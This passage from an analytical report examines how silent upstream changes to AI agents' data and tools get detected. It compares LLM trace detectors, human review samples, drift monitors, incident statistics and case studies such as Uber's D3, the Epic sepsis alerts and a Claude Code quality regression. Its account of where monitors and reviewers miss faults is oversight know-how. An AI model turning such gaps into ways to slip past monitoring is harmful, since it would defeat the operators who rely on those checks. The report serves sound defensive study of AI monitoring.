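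Requiring agents to verify their own actions therefore looks more promising than asking them to be careful. Verification worked here because the tool that displayed bookings was still accurate. In variant B, the order-lookup tool would return the list price every time the refund agent queried it, so the agent would have to check a different source.

### Detectors that read the whole trace

The most complex detectors read a trace, a log of everything that happened during a task, including each call and its duration, inputs and outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, collected 275 traces from five multi-agent applications. They introduced ten types of fault, with 25 traces for each, and kept 25 traces without a fault. They then asked five language models to name the type of fault from the trace alone.

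The table gives the results for the two strongest detectors, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-v4-pro. A detector succeeded if the correct fault type was among its top three guesses or, for traces without a fault, if it reported no fault.

| What happened in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| A request to another agent timed out | 20 | 23 |
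| Another agent responded late | 13 | 7 |
| A tool responded late | 9 | 11 |
| An agent repeated the same call | 6 | 2 |
| A call went to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| A task went to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| A tool's output was corrupted | 5 | 4 |
| A safety check wrongly approved a request | 1 | 1 |
| An oversized response filled the context | 1 | 0 |
| No fault | 24 | 22 |

Corrupted output is the closest match to a silent change, and all five detectors did badly on it, with between 0 and 5 correct out of 25. Picking three of the eleven possible labels at random would get about seven right. The detectors may still have detected that something was wrong, because reporting the wrong type of fault would also raise an alarm, but that alarm would have sent the operator looking in the wrong place.

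False alarms would also be a burden. The two detectors in the table flagged 1 and 3 of the 25 clean traces. At those rates, the refund shop would get 80 to 240 false alarms a day if it ran either detector on every proposal. The running cost is a smaller problem. DeepSeek-v4-pro processed all 275 traces in a compact format for $1.91, which would come to about $14 a day for 2,000 traces of similar length. Processing the full logs cost more than eight times as much and gave similar accuracy.

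Zhang, Li and colleagues then gave the detectors a fault-free trace of the same task for comparison. Qwen3-14B improved by 55 percentage points at recognising oversized responses and by 35 points at recognising slow tools, but recognition of corrupted output got worse by 5 to 15 points across the detectors tested. A fault-free trace shows how long a tool usually takes, but it doesn't show which of two plausible outputs is right.

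Detectors do better with more specific guidance. He, Dong and colleagues asked a language model to find runs in which an agent had relied on a false value. Given the trace, the tools' schemas and the company's policies, the model found 56 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3 of 39 clean runs. When the researchers also explained which information would contradict the false value, it found 83 percent and wrongly flagged 5 of 32. However, an operator could give such guidance only for a fault that someone had already thought of.

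Even with guidance, the detector needs evidence in the trace. Another system, AgentRx, found 93 percent of these runs when the agent had seen contradicting information before using the false value, 90 percent when it saw the information afterwards, and 9 percent when the trace contained no such information. A trace of a variant B refund contains no contradicting information unless the shop adds the payment record, and then a simple comparison of the amounts would find the error without a language model.

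## Records of many incidents and surveys of practice

Incident records cover real faults in organisations where both people and monitors had a chance to notice them. Some records also include who or what reported the problem first. Researchers using these records cannot choose the faults, as they could in an experiment, and may not know when each one began.

### Who reports incidents first

The largest count comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents from the company's generative AI services, collected between June 2020 and February 2024, with the same number from its other cloud services.

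| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

People reported 38 percent of incidents in the AI services, nearly three times their share in the other cloud services. False alarms don't explain the difference, because leaving them out raises the people's share only to 39 percent. Monitors aren't always more prone to false alarms than people, since their false-alarm rate was lower in the other cloud services.

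Yan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to immature monitoring. About 46 percent of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 in the other services. Yan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to sensitive settings. For example, one monitor raises an alarm when more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour, and a lower limit would produce more false alarms.

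If this explanation is right, people should detect a smaller share of incidents as monitoring improves. The share is lower in a newer Microsoft study. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. Monitors detected 115 of them (74 percent) before customers reported a problem, but not the other 26 percent. The study covers only serious incidents on one platform, so the drop from 38 to 26 percent may not be a trend.

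The newer incidents should also have been easy for a monitor to detect. The published breakdown assigns an HTTP error code to all 156, so none was silent in the sense used here. Monitors still missed a quarter of them. Ranganathan and colleagues mention permissive alarm limits, misconfigured alerts and services with too little traffic to trigger an alarm. Organisations therefore can't assume a monitor will catch even visible failures unless someone has set it up properly and tested it.

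The earlier study includes some silent failures. In a closer analysis of high-severity incidents, Yan and colleagues classed 49.8 percent as degraded performance, 35.7 percent as failed deployments and 14.5 percent as invalid outputs, where the service returned a bad answer without an error. Users often reported the invalid outputs, though the paper doesn't give a percentage. Even if invalid outputs were as common among all incidents as among the high-severity ones, and people reported every one, they would make up well under half of the 38.3 percent of incidents that people reported. So most of the human reports probably concerned failures that a suitable monitor could have detected.

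Reports from monitors were also more useful than reports from people. Engineers had to reassign about 9 percent of monitor-reported AI incidents to another team, compared with 14 percent of those that people reported. They also resolved the monitor-reported incidents faster, partly because the alarms often linked to a troubleshooting guide. However, alarms take up staff time even when the problem goes away by itself. In 75 of the 156 newer incidents, staff only watched until the service recovered.

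Monitors detect failed calls more easily than poor answers from a model. Todd Underwood, who led reliability work on machine learning at Google, said in a 2021 talk that the public is the first to detect many incidents because quality is so hard to monitor (Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*). This is an experienced engineer's judgement and isn't backed by a count of incidents.

### Changes that affect part of the data

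In 2023, the ride-hailing company Uber published a more detailed account of silent data faults. Its fares have several components, such as surge pricing and tolls. An experiment changed how the Uber app logged fares, and one component went missing from an important dataset for 10 percent of sessions in key US cities. A data scientist noticed the missing data after 45 days.

Uber trains its fare models on this dataset, and its managers use the share of sessions with each component to judge the state of the market. In Uber's simulations, corrupting a fare component in 30 percent of sessions reduced incremental gross bookings by 0.23 percent. Uber estimates that an incident like the real one, with 10 percent of sessions affected for 45 days, would cost it millions of dollars in revenue.

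The fault resembles variant A's blank discount field but affected twice the share of sessions. If people had checked 40 random sessions a day and noticed the missing component in 40 percent of the affected ones, they would have had a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once within two days. Uber describes no such reviews, so the 45 days are probably how long it took someone to come across the gap. This is strong evidence against relying on chance but only weak evidence against planned samples.

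The fare incident was part of a pattern. Uber divided its data incidents from 2022 into complete losses, which usually follow a failed pipeline or an infrastructure outage, and partial losses, which are generally silent. Partial losses took five times as long to detect on average. Uber also estimated that tests for drift in individual columns could have detected almost half of the past incidents. This estimate may be optimistic, since it is easy to pick the right test after learning what went wrong.

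Uber built its dataset drift detector, D3, around these tests. It works in four steps:

1. Software picks a dataset's most-used columns and chooses monitors to suit the data type, such as the share of blanks or the median of a numeric column.
2. It calculates each monitor's values for the past 90 days.
3. Every day, a forecasting model predicts the range in which the new value should fall, allowing for trends and seasons.
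4. If the value falls outside a wider, more cautious range, D3 alerts the staff on call.

Staff can mark an alert as true or false, and D3 leaves the data from true incidents out of later forecasts so that a long fault doesn't gradually shift what it predicts as normal. D3 also turns off alerts for columns whose values are too erratic to predict. This prevents many false alarms, but D3 would not report a harmful change in one of those columns.

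D3 also calculates values separately for each city, and for each combination of app version and operating system, because faults often begin with a new release or a launch in one place. This could help the refund shop a great deal. Suppose variant B's list-price error affects only orders from one app version, which make up 5 percent of the total. The mean price for that version rises by 10 percent, while the mean for all orders rises by only 0.5 percent. A rise of three standard errors then requires

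0.10 = 3/√N, so N = 30² = 900

At 100 such orders a day, this takes nine days, compared with 180 if the shop monitored all orders together. However, Uber warns that small groups provide less data for learning the normal pattern, which can lead to more false alarms. More groups also mean more tests. If the shop raised the limit to four standard errors to compensate, it would need 1,600 orders, or 16 days, which is still far less than 180.

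After launching D3, Uber used it to monitor more than 300 of its most important datasets. D3 detected more than six production problems, including columns that went blank after upstream changes. Uber reports 95.23 percent accuracy on one type of table and an average detection time of two days, which it describes as more than a 20-fold improvement.

These are the builder's own figures, and they compare before and after without a control group of unmonitored datasets. The "before" figure also seems to come from the fare incident alone, since 45 days is 22.5 times as long as two. That case was notoriously slow, so using it as the baseline makes the improvement look larger. The average also can't include changes that nobody has found. Still, a daily check for blanks should easily detect that 10 percent of a column is missing, so two days is believable for faults of that kind.

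Uber's fare models were working as designed when the data changed, and an older record from Google suggests that this is common. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined a decade of outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most of the outages, 60 of 96 according to the Stanford course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), had causes that were not specific to machine learning. These causes were typically scheduler errors or incorrect joins of data from several sources.

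*Demystifying ML in Production*, a Google talk (McGlohon, 2021), gives slightly different figures for the same research, with 30 percent of causes inherent to machine learning and 40 percent to distributed systems. The first count implies a machine-learning share of 37.5 percent. The categories may differ, but machine learning accounts for a minority of the outages in both.

An operator who tests only the model would therefore miss the source of many failures. According to the course notes, a large share of apparent data shifts on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors, such as a bug in the pipeline or the wrong model version. Staff can fix such errors once they find them, so drift alarms are more useful than the holiday-sale example might suggest. But the published summaries of Google's record classify outages by cause and do not count how many were detected by people or by monitors.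 The record also predates today's agents, which depend on many more tools maintained by outsiders.

### How organisations check their agents

Incident records contain little about agents, so surveys are the main evidence on whether organisations review agents' work in a way that could reveal a silent change. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. They report that 74 percent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

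The 74 percent figure comes from only 31 people with deployed systems, 23 of whom reported using human evaluation. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52 percent chose a language model as a judge while 42 percent chose rule-based checks. The answers therefore show that most of these teams use human evaluation, but not that they mainly rely on it. Even a random sample of 31 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 57 to 86 percent, and this sample came largely from professional networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

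Human evaluation also covers much more than review samples, including experts who help write test questions during development, users who check an answer before relying on it, and engineers who carry out an agent's recommendation themselves. In 68 percent of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Such frequent checks are closer to full review than to sampling. They give people more chances to notice a wrong proposal, but also more routine approvals, which they may tire of.

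Two of the 20 teams do use a review sample. A language model rates its confidence in each output, and the teams send low-confidence outputs to experts and have people check a random percentage of the high-confidence ones. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Without the review, that team would get feedback only through delayed approvals or financial losses.

The random sampling makes this a good design for catching silent changes, because a refund based on a wrong but believable price would probably get a high confidence rating. Pan and colleagues don't report the sample sizes, how many errors reviewers catch or whether a sample has ever revealed an upstream change, all of which would be more useful here than the 74 percent.

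Some organisations have since become more cautious about removing human review. VentureBeat asked whether they let agents change production systems after automated tests but no human review. The share of organisations deploying agents that did so or were working towards it fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

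Both percentages include organisations that planned to allow such changes within a year. In August, 32 percent already did, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups, with 140 respondents in August, so such a large shift within a month may partly reflect who answered. But the decline also appeared among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88 to 61 percent, so a change in respondents' seniority can't explain all of it.

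Caution about automated tests seems justified. Among organisations that test agents before deployment, 61 percent had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure for customers within the past year. Plumb doesn't say how many of these failures followed an upstream change. Tests run before deployment can't detect later changes.

Human approval doesn't solve the problem of silent changes in an agent's inputs if reviewers see nothing about the data or tools behind a proposal. The survey answers also show no clear preference for human review over monitoring. When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30 percent of respondents chose human review and 26 percent chose production monitoring, a difference too small to mean much.

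### What the records leave out

In the incident records, "people" rarely means planned reviewers. Yan and colleagues combine engineers and customers in one category. Ranganathan and colleagues distinguish only between incidents that monitors detected before customers reported them and all other incidents. Uber doesn't say what prompted the data scientist's discovery. None of these records counts review samples separately, so they don't show how often a sample has revealed a silent change.

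In *Evaluation Blindness*, the independent researcher Bajaj (2026) classified 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents (53 percent) as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review, weeks to months after they began. This figure isn't evidence that people are good at finding silent failures, because discovery by people is part of the definition. The incidents were also drawn from court documents, regulatory filings and similar sources, which are more likely to cover failures that did serious harm.

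The difference between a customer and a reviewer matters a lot for the refund agent because few shoppers would report a refund that was too large. Customers of a cloud service complain when it stops working, so a high share of incidents reported by people at Microsoft is little reason for the shop to expect reports of its own errors.

The share of recorded incidents found by people also depends on how good the monitors are. Suppose 100 silent changes occur, monitors find 50, and people find a fifth of the remaining 50. The record then contains 60 incidents, of which people found 10, or 17 percent. If the monitors had found only 20 and people again found a fifth of the rest, people would have found 16 of 36 recorded incidents, or 44 percent, despite being no better at finding changes. The gap between 13.7 and 38.3 percent at Microsoft could have arisen in the same way, which would fit the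 explanation that the AI services had less suitable monitors.

The record in the first case also omits 40 changes that nobody found, and the record in the second omits 64. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that providers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects. An extra $10 on one refund in twenty would be such an effect. The paper also notes that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Incident records could therefore omit successes of human review, because a wrong refund that a reviewer stops before payment may never count as an incident.

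Reviewers can detect a failure and still record the wrong cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of a research system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers had blamed a different agent in 21 of 25 such runs. They may sometimes have been right, because an agent can make a serious mistake before the filter intervenes. But anyone relying on those labels would try to improve the agents and overlook the filter.

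Wang and colleagues also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of all runs, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. These were benchmark tasks, so the percentages may not apply to agents in production. The runs still illustrate why an incident record should list the time of the first warning separately from the time someone understood the problem.

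An organisation could make its own records much more informative by noting every method that detected a change, instead of only the first. It could then borrow a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

N = n₁n₂/m

Here n₁ is the number of changes monitors found, n₂ the number reviewers found, and m the number both found. Suppose monitors find 30 changes in a year and reviewers find 20, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 20/12 = 50. Together the two methods found 38, so about 12 changes went undetected.

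In practice, staff would repair many changes soon after the first alarm, before the other method had enough time to detect them. The organisation could avoid this by storing affected proposals and later mixing them into the normal review queue without telling the reviewers. The formula also assumes that a change which escapes one method is no more likely to escape the other. Variant B violates this assumption, since a believable price can get past both a monitor of the mean price and a reviewer who sees only the lookup result. If many changes were of that kind, the true number of undetected changes would be higher than 12.

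## Single incidents examined closely

Detailed accounts of single incidents often describe what the automatic checks were monitoring when something went wrong, which incident counts rarely do. Most also identify who noticed the problem. Only one of the organisations below reports having people score a regular sample of a system's work. For the others, whether a random sample would have revealed the change must be inferred from the published facts.

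### Records that go missing

The advertising company InMarket turns data from phone apps, such as ad views, clicks and locations, into audience counts that clients use to set their budgets. In *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, Arun (2026) describes an incident from a former job as an engineer there. An outside ad network renamed a field without warning. InMarket's software used that field to match records, so the matching failed and the audience counts collapsed, leaving them 40 percent wrong for 11 days.

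No alarm went off, because the checks covered only whether jobs finished and data loaded. A client noticed that its campaign was doing badly, and engineers then traced the problem to the renamed field. In a second incident, a feed from phone apps stopped. The monitoring checked only that the day's storage folder existed, so it did not detect that the folder was empty. Three days of data were lost before a client, again the first to notice, saw zeros on a dashboard.

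If InMarket's staff had checked 40 random records a day in the finished data, they would probably have found nothing, because the remaining records were probably correct and the missing ones couldn't be drawn. In the detection formula, the affected share would have been close to zero. Likewise, a sample of existing proposals can't show which proposals are missing, however large the sample or careful the reviewers.

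Reviewers can find missing records by sampling from the source instead. If 40 percent of incoming events never reach the finished data, reviewers who trace six random events through the system have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁶) of finding at least one that disappeared. The refund shop could likewise sample customers' requests rather than the agent's proposals. If the lookup tool stopped returning some orders and the agent closed those requests without proposing anything, a sample of proposals would not reveal the failure.

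Software could also have caught the InMarket fault. A check on field names would have flagged the first renamed data as soon as it arrived, and Arun now recommends comparing incoming fields with a registry before any processing. A check on totals would probably have worked too. With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, a 40 percent drop would trigger an alarm on the first day unless the count's standard deviation was more than 13 percent of its average. One small segment may well vary that much as campaigns start and end, but the total over all segments probably doesn't. Arun writes that a 40 percent drop can hide in normal variation for days at a company that processes billions of events, but this one more likely went unnoticed because nobody had set an alarm on the counts.

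### More alerts than usual

A fixed sample is equally uninformative when a system produces too many proposals. Epic Systems supplies hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high enough. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model gave spurious alerts. The model was receiving the same data fields for a changed patient population.

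Nurses were the first to notice, reporting that alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's clinical AI committee then paused the model, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient.

None of the published accounts mentions an automatic check on the number of alerts, but later data show what one would have recorded. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's:

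| Days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent. A limit three standard deviations above that period's average would be 10.3 percent, and the share passed it in the second week, at 10.6 percent. A monitor on the share could therefore have raised an alarm one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. A monitor on the number of alerts would have been slower, because hospitals were cancelling operations and had fewer patients. Its limit would be about 1,047 alerts a day, which the hospitals passed only in the fourth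 week.

This comparison somewhat favours the monitor. Counts from a single hospital vary more than pooled counts, so an alarm in Michigan might have come later. The nurses may also have complained well before the pause, but nobody published the date of their first report.

The monitor also couldn't have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the increase may have been justified. The nurses and doctors, unlike the monitor, could compare the alerts with the patients' actual condition.

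A daily review of 40 random alerts would contain 40 alerts whether the hospitals produced 900 or 1,500, so it couldn't reveal the growing volume, only a growing share of unjustified alerts. If every alert beyond the usual rate was unjustified, those alerts made up 56 percent of the total by the fourth week. Reviewers who caught 40 percent of them would then have needed only 12 reviews for a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one. A sample would therefore probably have worked, provided that reviewers had the patients' charts and knew how many alerts were unjustified in normal times. But counting the alerts requires no reviewers, so a refund shop should count its agent's proposals too.

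Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar division of work. Clinicians would report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, while the committee would track technical changes and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. The committee would also reply to each person who made a report, to encourage further reporting. Their examples of technical changes include routine updates to record software that alter what a variable means, much like the change to the price field in variant B.

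### A customer manager's question

PagerDuty, which sells software that alerts staff to technical incidents, uses a model to score how likely each of its customers is to leave. Pin (2022), in *Minimizing Data Science Model Drift by Leveraging PagerDuty*, writes that an upstream change in January 2021 led to a wrong score, which stayed live for a few days. The data team found and fixed the fault immediately after a manager who worked with customers asked about the score. Pin doesn't specify what changed or what the automatic checks covered at the time.

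The team later added tests on the model's output. One compares the share of customers in each of four risk groups with the expected share, and another raises an alarm if the monthly average score moves more than 2.5 percent from its historical mean. Once, the shares fell outside their limits and one metric hardly varied. The data scientist on call guessed from experience that the metric had dropped to zero because a table hadn't updated. Correct scores were live again within thirty minutes, before any customer manager noticed.

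This is one of the few published cases that allow a comparison of people and monitors within the same organisation. The monitors appear to have done much better, but the two faults were different, and a metric stuck at zero is easy to detect. The thirty minutes also seem to be counted from the alert rather than from when the table failed to update. The team had designed these tests to detect a change in what counts as a lost customer, but they caught a data fault. More than fifty base tables feed the model's data, and a check on its output can reveal a serious fault in any of them.

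Whether a random sample would have revealed the January fault depends on how many scores were wrong, which Pin doesn't report. If half were wrong and reviewers questioned 40 percent of those, 14 reviews would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one wrong score. If only 5 percent were wrong, it would take 149 reviews, the same number as for the refund agent. This suggests that a sample would have revealed a widespread fault, but only if the reviewers knew the customers as well as that manager did.

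### A small drop in quality

For a company that builds on Claude Code, every update to the agent is an upstream change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three updates:

1. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It restored the old setting on April 7.
2. On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
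3. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic announced the lower reasoning effort through a notice in the product, so that change wasn't silent for everyone. But people running the agent in an automated pipeline could easily miss an on-screen notice.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Anthropic took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause. The company had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it struggled to tell them from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. It says users' reports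 and reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

A drop of that size is very hard for reviewers to detect. Suppose 30 percent of a coding agent's changes are normally faulty and an update raises this to 33 percent. The formula for detecting a higher flag rate gives about 1,470 reviews if reviewers never miss a fault, which would take 37 days at 40 reviews a day. If they catch only 40 percent of faults, they would need about 4,700 reviews, or nearly four months. The instruction was in place for four days, so a random sample would probably not have revealed it. If Anthropic's 3 percent is relative to the earlier score, the drop was smaller than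 the three points assumed here.

The deletion bug affected only resumed sessions, so it would have been easier to find in a sample of those sessions than in a sample of all work, where it would have been diluted. Reviewers could have found it sooner by recording whether each piece of work came from a resumed session, but they would have needed a reason to record that.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports Claude's analysis of 234,760 tool calls made between late January and April 1, taken from one heavy user's logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo. The table shows how many files the agent read per edit, which is an automatic signal, and how often the user stopped it, which is a human one.

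| Period | Files read per edit | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

Both signals moved in the same period, so the person and the software could have detected a shift at about the same time. But the user was supervising the agent as it worked, which is much closer to full review than to sampling. The published shares imply about 16,000 tool calls in the earliest period, so the 0.9 baseline comes from only about 15 interruptions. By March the user was also running more sessions on more projects, which could have affected both signals.

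Neither signal revealed the cause. The user blamed an update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this update changed only the display, not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's three updates can't explain the whole decline, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest update. A new model that Anthropic released in Claude Code that month may partly explain the decline.

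This user was watching the agent. InfoQ quotes another user who observed that people working directly with the agent notice such drops, but that in automated pipelines the drops go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Logs that make runs comparable

Automated monitoring worked for an Amazon warehouse agent that diagnoses alarms from robots and conveyors by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. The agent used to write new code to query the data at each point. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, replaced most of this code with fixed tools, one for each decision. Every tool call leaves a log entry with the tool's version, inputs and output, and a second agent reviews these logs in batches.

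The fixed tools and their logs exposed three inconsistencies in the data. One source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75, and the monitoring agent detected the shift in the distribution of values. Another source reported all events to date, although the procedure called for only those currently active. The tool that used this source had passed its tests before release, but the monitoring agent flagged how often it returned "true". The third inconsistency was a field whose type differed between the test and live systems. The fixed tool failed with an error on this field, whereas the agent's freshly written code had adapted to the difference without reporting it.

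Kujanpää and colleagues argue that code that varied between runs had hidden such faults, because a difference in results could come from the code or from the data. A fixed tool always gives the same output for the same input, so a change in the pattern of outputs must come from the inputs. This is a good reason, apart from speed, to use fixed tools for repeated steps. The evidence is limited because only the switch to decimals was clearly a change during operation, and Kujanpää and colleagues don't report how long detection took or how many false alarms the monitoring agent raised.

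A random sample of alarms might also have revealed the switch to decimals. Each alarm passes through 3 to 10 of the 44 decision points, so if the agent used them all equally often, one faulty source would affect between 7 and 23 percent of alarms. If reviewers noticed the fault in 40 percent of the affected alarms they read, they would need between about 30 and 110 reviews for a 95 percent chance of catching it. The catch rate could well be higher, because each tool shows the observed value next to its threshold, and 0.75 looks odd beside a threshold of, say, 60. A sample would therefore probably have worked, though software could detect the hundredfold drop within a few calls.

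Before each release, the new version of the agent ran alongside the old one on live alarms, and people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. This tests a new version well, but it would probably miss an upstream change, since both versions read the same altered data and could make the same mistake.

An incident at Amazon's online shop in March 2026 shows how a person can approve a proposal based on an outdated source. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki. It calls this the only one of several recent outages that involved AI tools, and says the underlying cause was a system that let one team's error spread too far. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, before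 someone deleted the reference.

However much the AI was to blame, a person considered this proposal before it took effect and accepted it. Amazon hasn't published what its automatic checks covered or how long the wiki had been out of date. Checking a random sample of the tool's advice would probably have helped only if reviewers compared the advice with the current system, because advice that matches an old wiki page can look well supported.

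### An agent with a regular review sample

The interviewing agent in *Reliability of AI Agents* is the case most like the refund shop, because people regularly scored a sample of its work. It conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 video job interviews a week. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in five months, well under 1 percent of the total, usually in batches every two weeks.

Scores in the review sample moved substantially between the releases listed in the agent's change log, apparently in a few abrupt steps. Possible causes include unlogged changes to settings, a supplier altering a model under the same name, and a different mix of job candidates. A review sample can therefore pick up movement that an organisation's own records don't explain. But detecting the movement took a statistical analysis of the whole period, and the analysis didn't identify the cause.

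The analysis was necessary partly because the reviewers had changed. The average score changes between two batches by

(θ′ − θ) + Σ(sᵣ′ − sᵣ)γᵣ + noise

Here θ is the agent's true reliability, sᵣ is the share of recordings that reviewer r scores, γᵣ is how generously that reviewer scores, and a prime marks the later batch. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one took over about half the recordings, which alone would have lowered the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations. That offset most of the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 standard deviations over the five months.

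A refund shop could likewise mistake a strict new reviewer for an upstream change, or miss a real change because a lenient reviewer had just started. The shop can guard against both errors by assigning refunds to reviewers at random and tracking each reviewer's flag rate separately. If every reviewer's rate rises at once, the cause is more likely to be the agent or its inputs.

The sample was also slow. Reviewers typically signed off a score about a week after the interview, and the wait for the next fortnightly batch could add another two weeks. In three weeks at its usual volume, the agent would have conducted at least 96,000 interviews.

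### Who noticed, and which cases become public

At InMarket, PagerDuty, the Michigan hospital and Claude Code, the people who noticed the problem were using the system's output for their own work. They also had something to compare it with, such as a campaign's results or a patient's condition. The refund shop's customers could also make a comparison, but they rarely complain about an overpayment.

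The InMarket and PagerDuty cases are weak evidence against automated monitoring, because the organisations had the necessary data but hadn't set up the right check. Bajaj calls this "incidental" blindness, as opposed to "structural" blindness, where no available signal could reveal the failure. Most of the failures Bajaj classified under model drift, integration and evaluation were incidental. In Variant B, the blindness is structural if the shop has only the lookup result, and incidental if it also has the payment records.

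These cases do not show a typical detection delay, because a change that someone fixes within an hour seldom leads to an article. Arun cites a 2023 survey by Monte Carlo, a data-monitoring software company, in which 68 percent of data teams reported an average detection time of four hours or more. That figure covers only the incidents the teams eventually found.

Many of the writers also had a remedy to recommend. PagerDuty sells the alerting software in its success story, Kujanpää and colleagues built the tools that exposed the warehouse faults, and Uber described its 45-day fare incident to introduce its own drift detector. None of these accounts includes a count of the harmless alarms that the same checks raised.

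Published cases, like incident records, probably leave out successes of human review. The lack of published cases in which a random sample revealed an upstream change is therefore only weak evidence that samples rarely reveal such changes.

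## Canary probes, staged releases and planted errors

An organisation can learn what its checks would catch before an incident happens by running its own tests while the agent works. Three such tests share the name or idea of a "canary", after the birds that coal miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than it affected people. The three are easy to confuse, but each tests a different part of the system.

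| Method | What the refund shop does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Canary probe | Regularly looks up test orders with known prices | A change in the tool or its data |
| Staged release | Gives a new version a small share of the work and compares it with the old one | A fault in the new version |
| Planted error | Puts deliberately wrong refunds in the review queue | How many errors reviewers miss |

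### Probes with known answers

The shop could pick 20 past orders at random, record what each customer paid, and send the order numbers through the live lookup tool every hour. Software would compare the returned prices with the recorded ones. If the tool started returning list prices for 5 percent of orders, as in variant B, the set would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one affected order. If it included one, the shop would learn of the change within an hour, after about four wrong refunds, whereas a monitor of the mean price would need half a year to detect it.

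In the other 36 percent of cases, none of the 20 orders is affected, so resending them never helps, however often the shop does it. Using 20 new orders each day would raise the chance of including an affected order to 87 percent after two days and 95 percent after three. Sending probes more often shortens the delay in detection only if the set includes an affected order, so the shop should first make sure its probes cover enough different orders.

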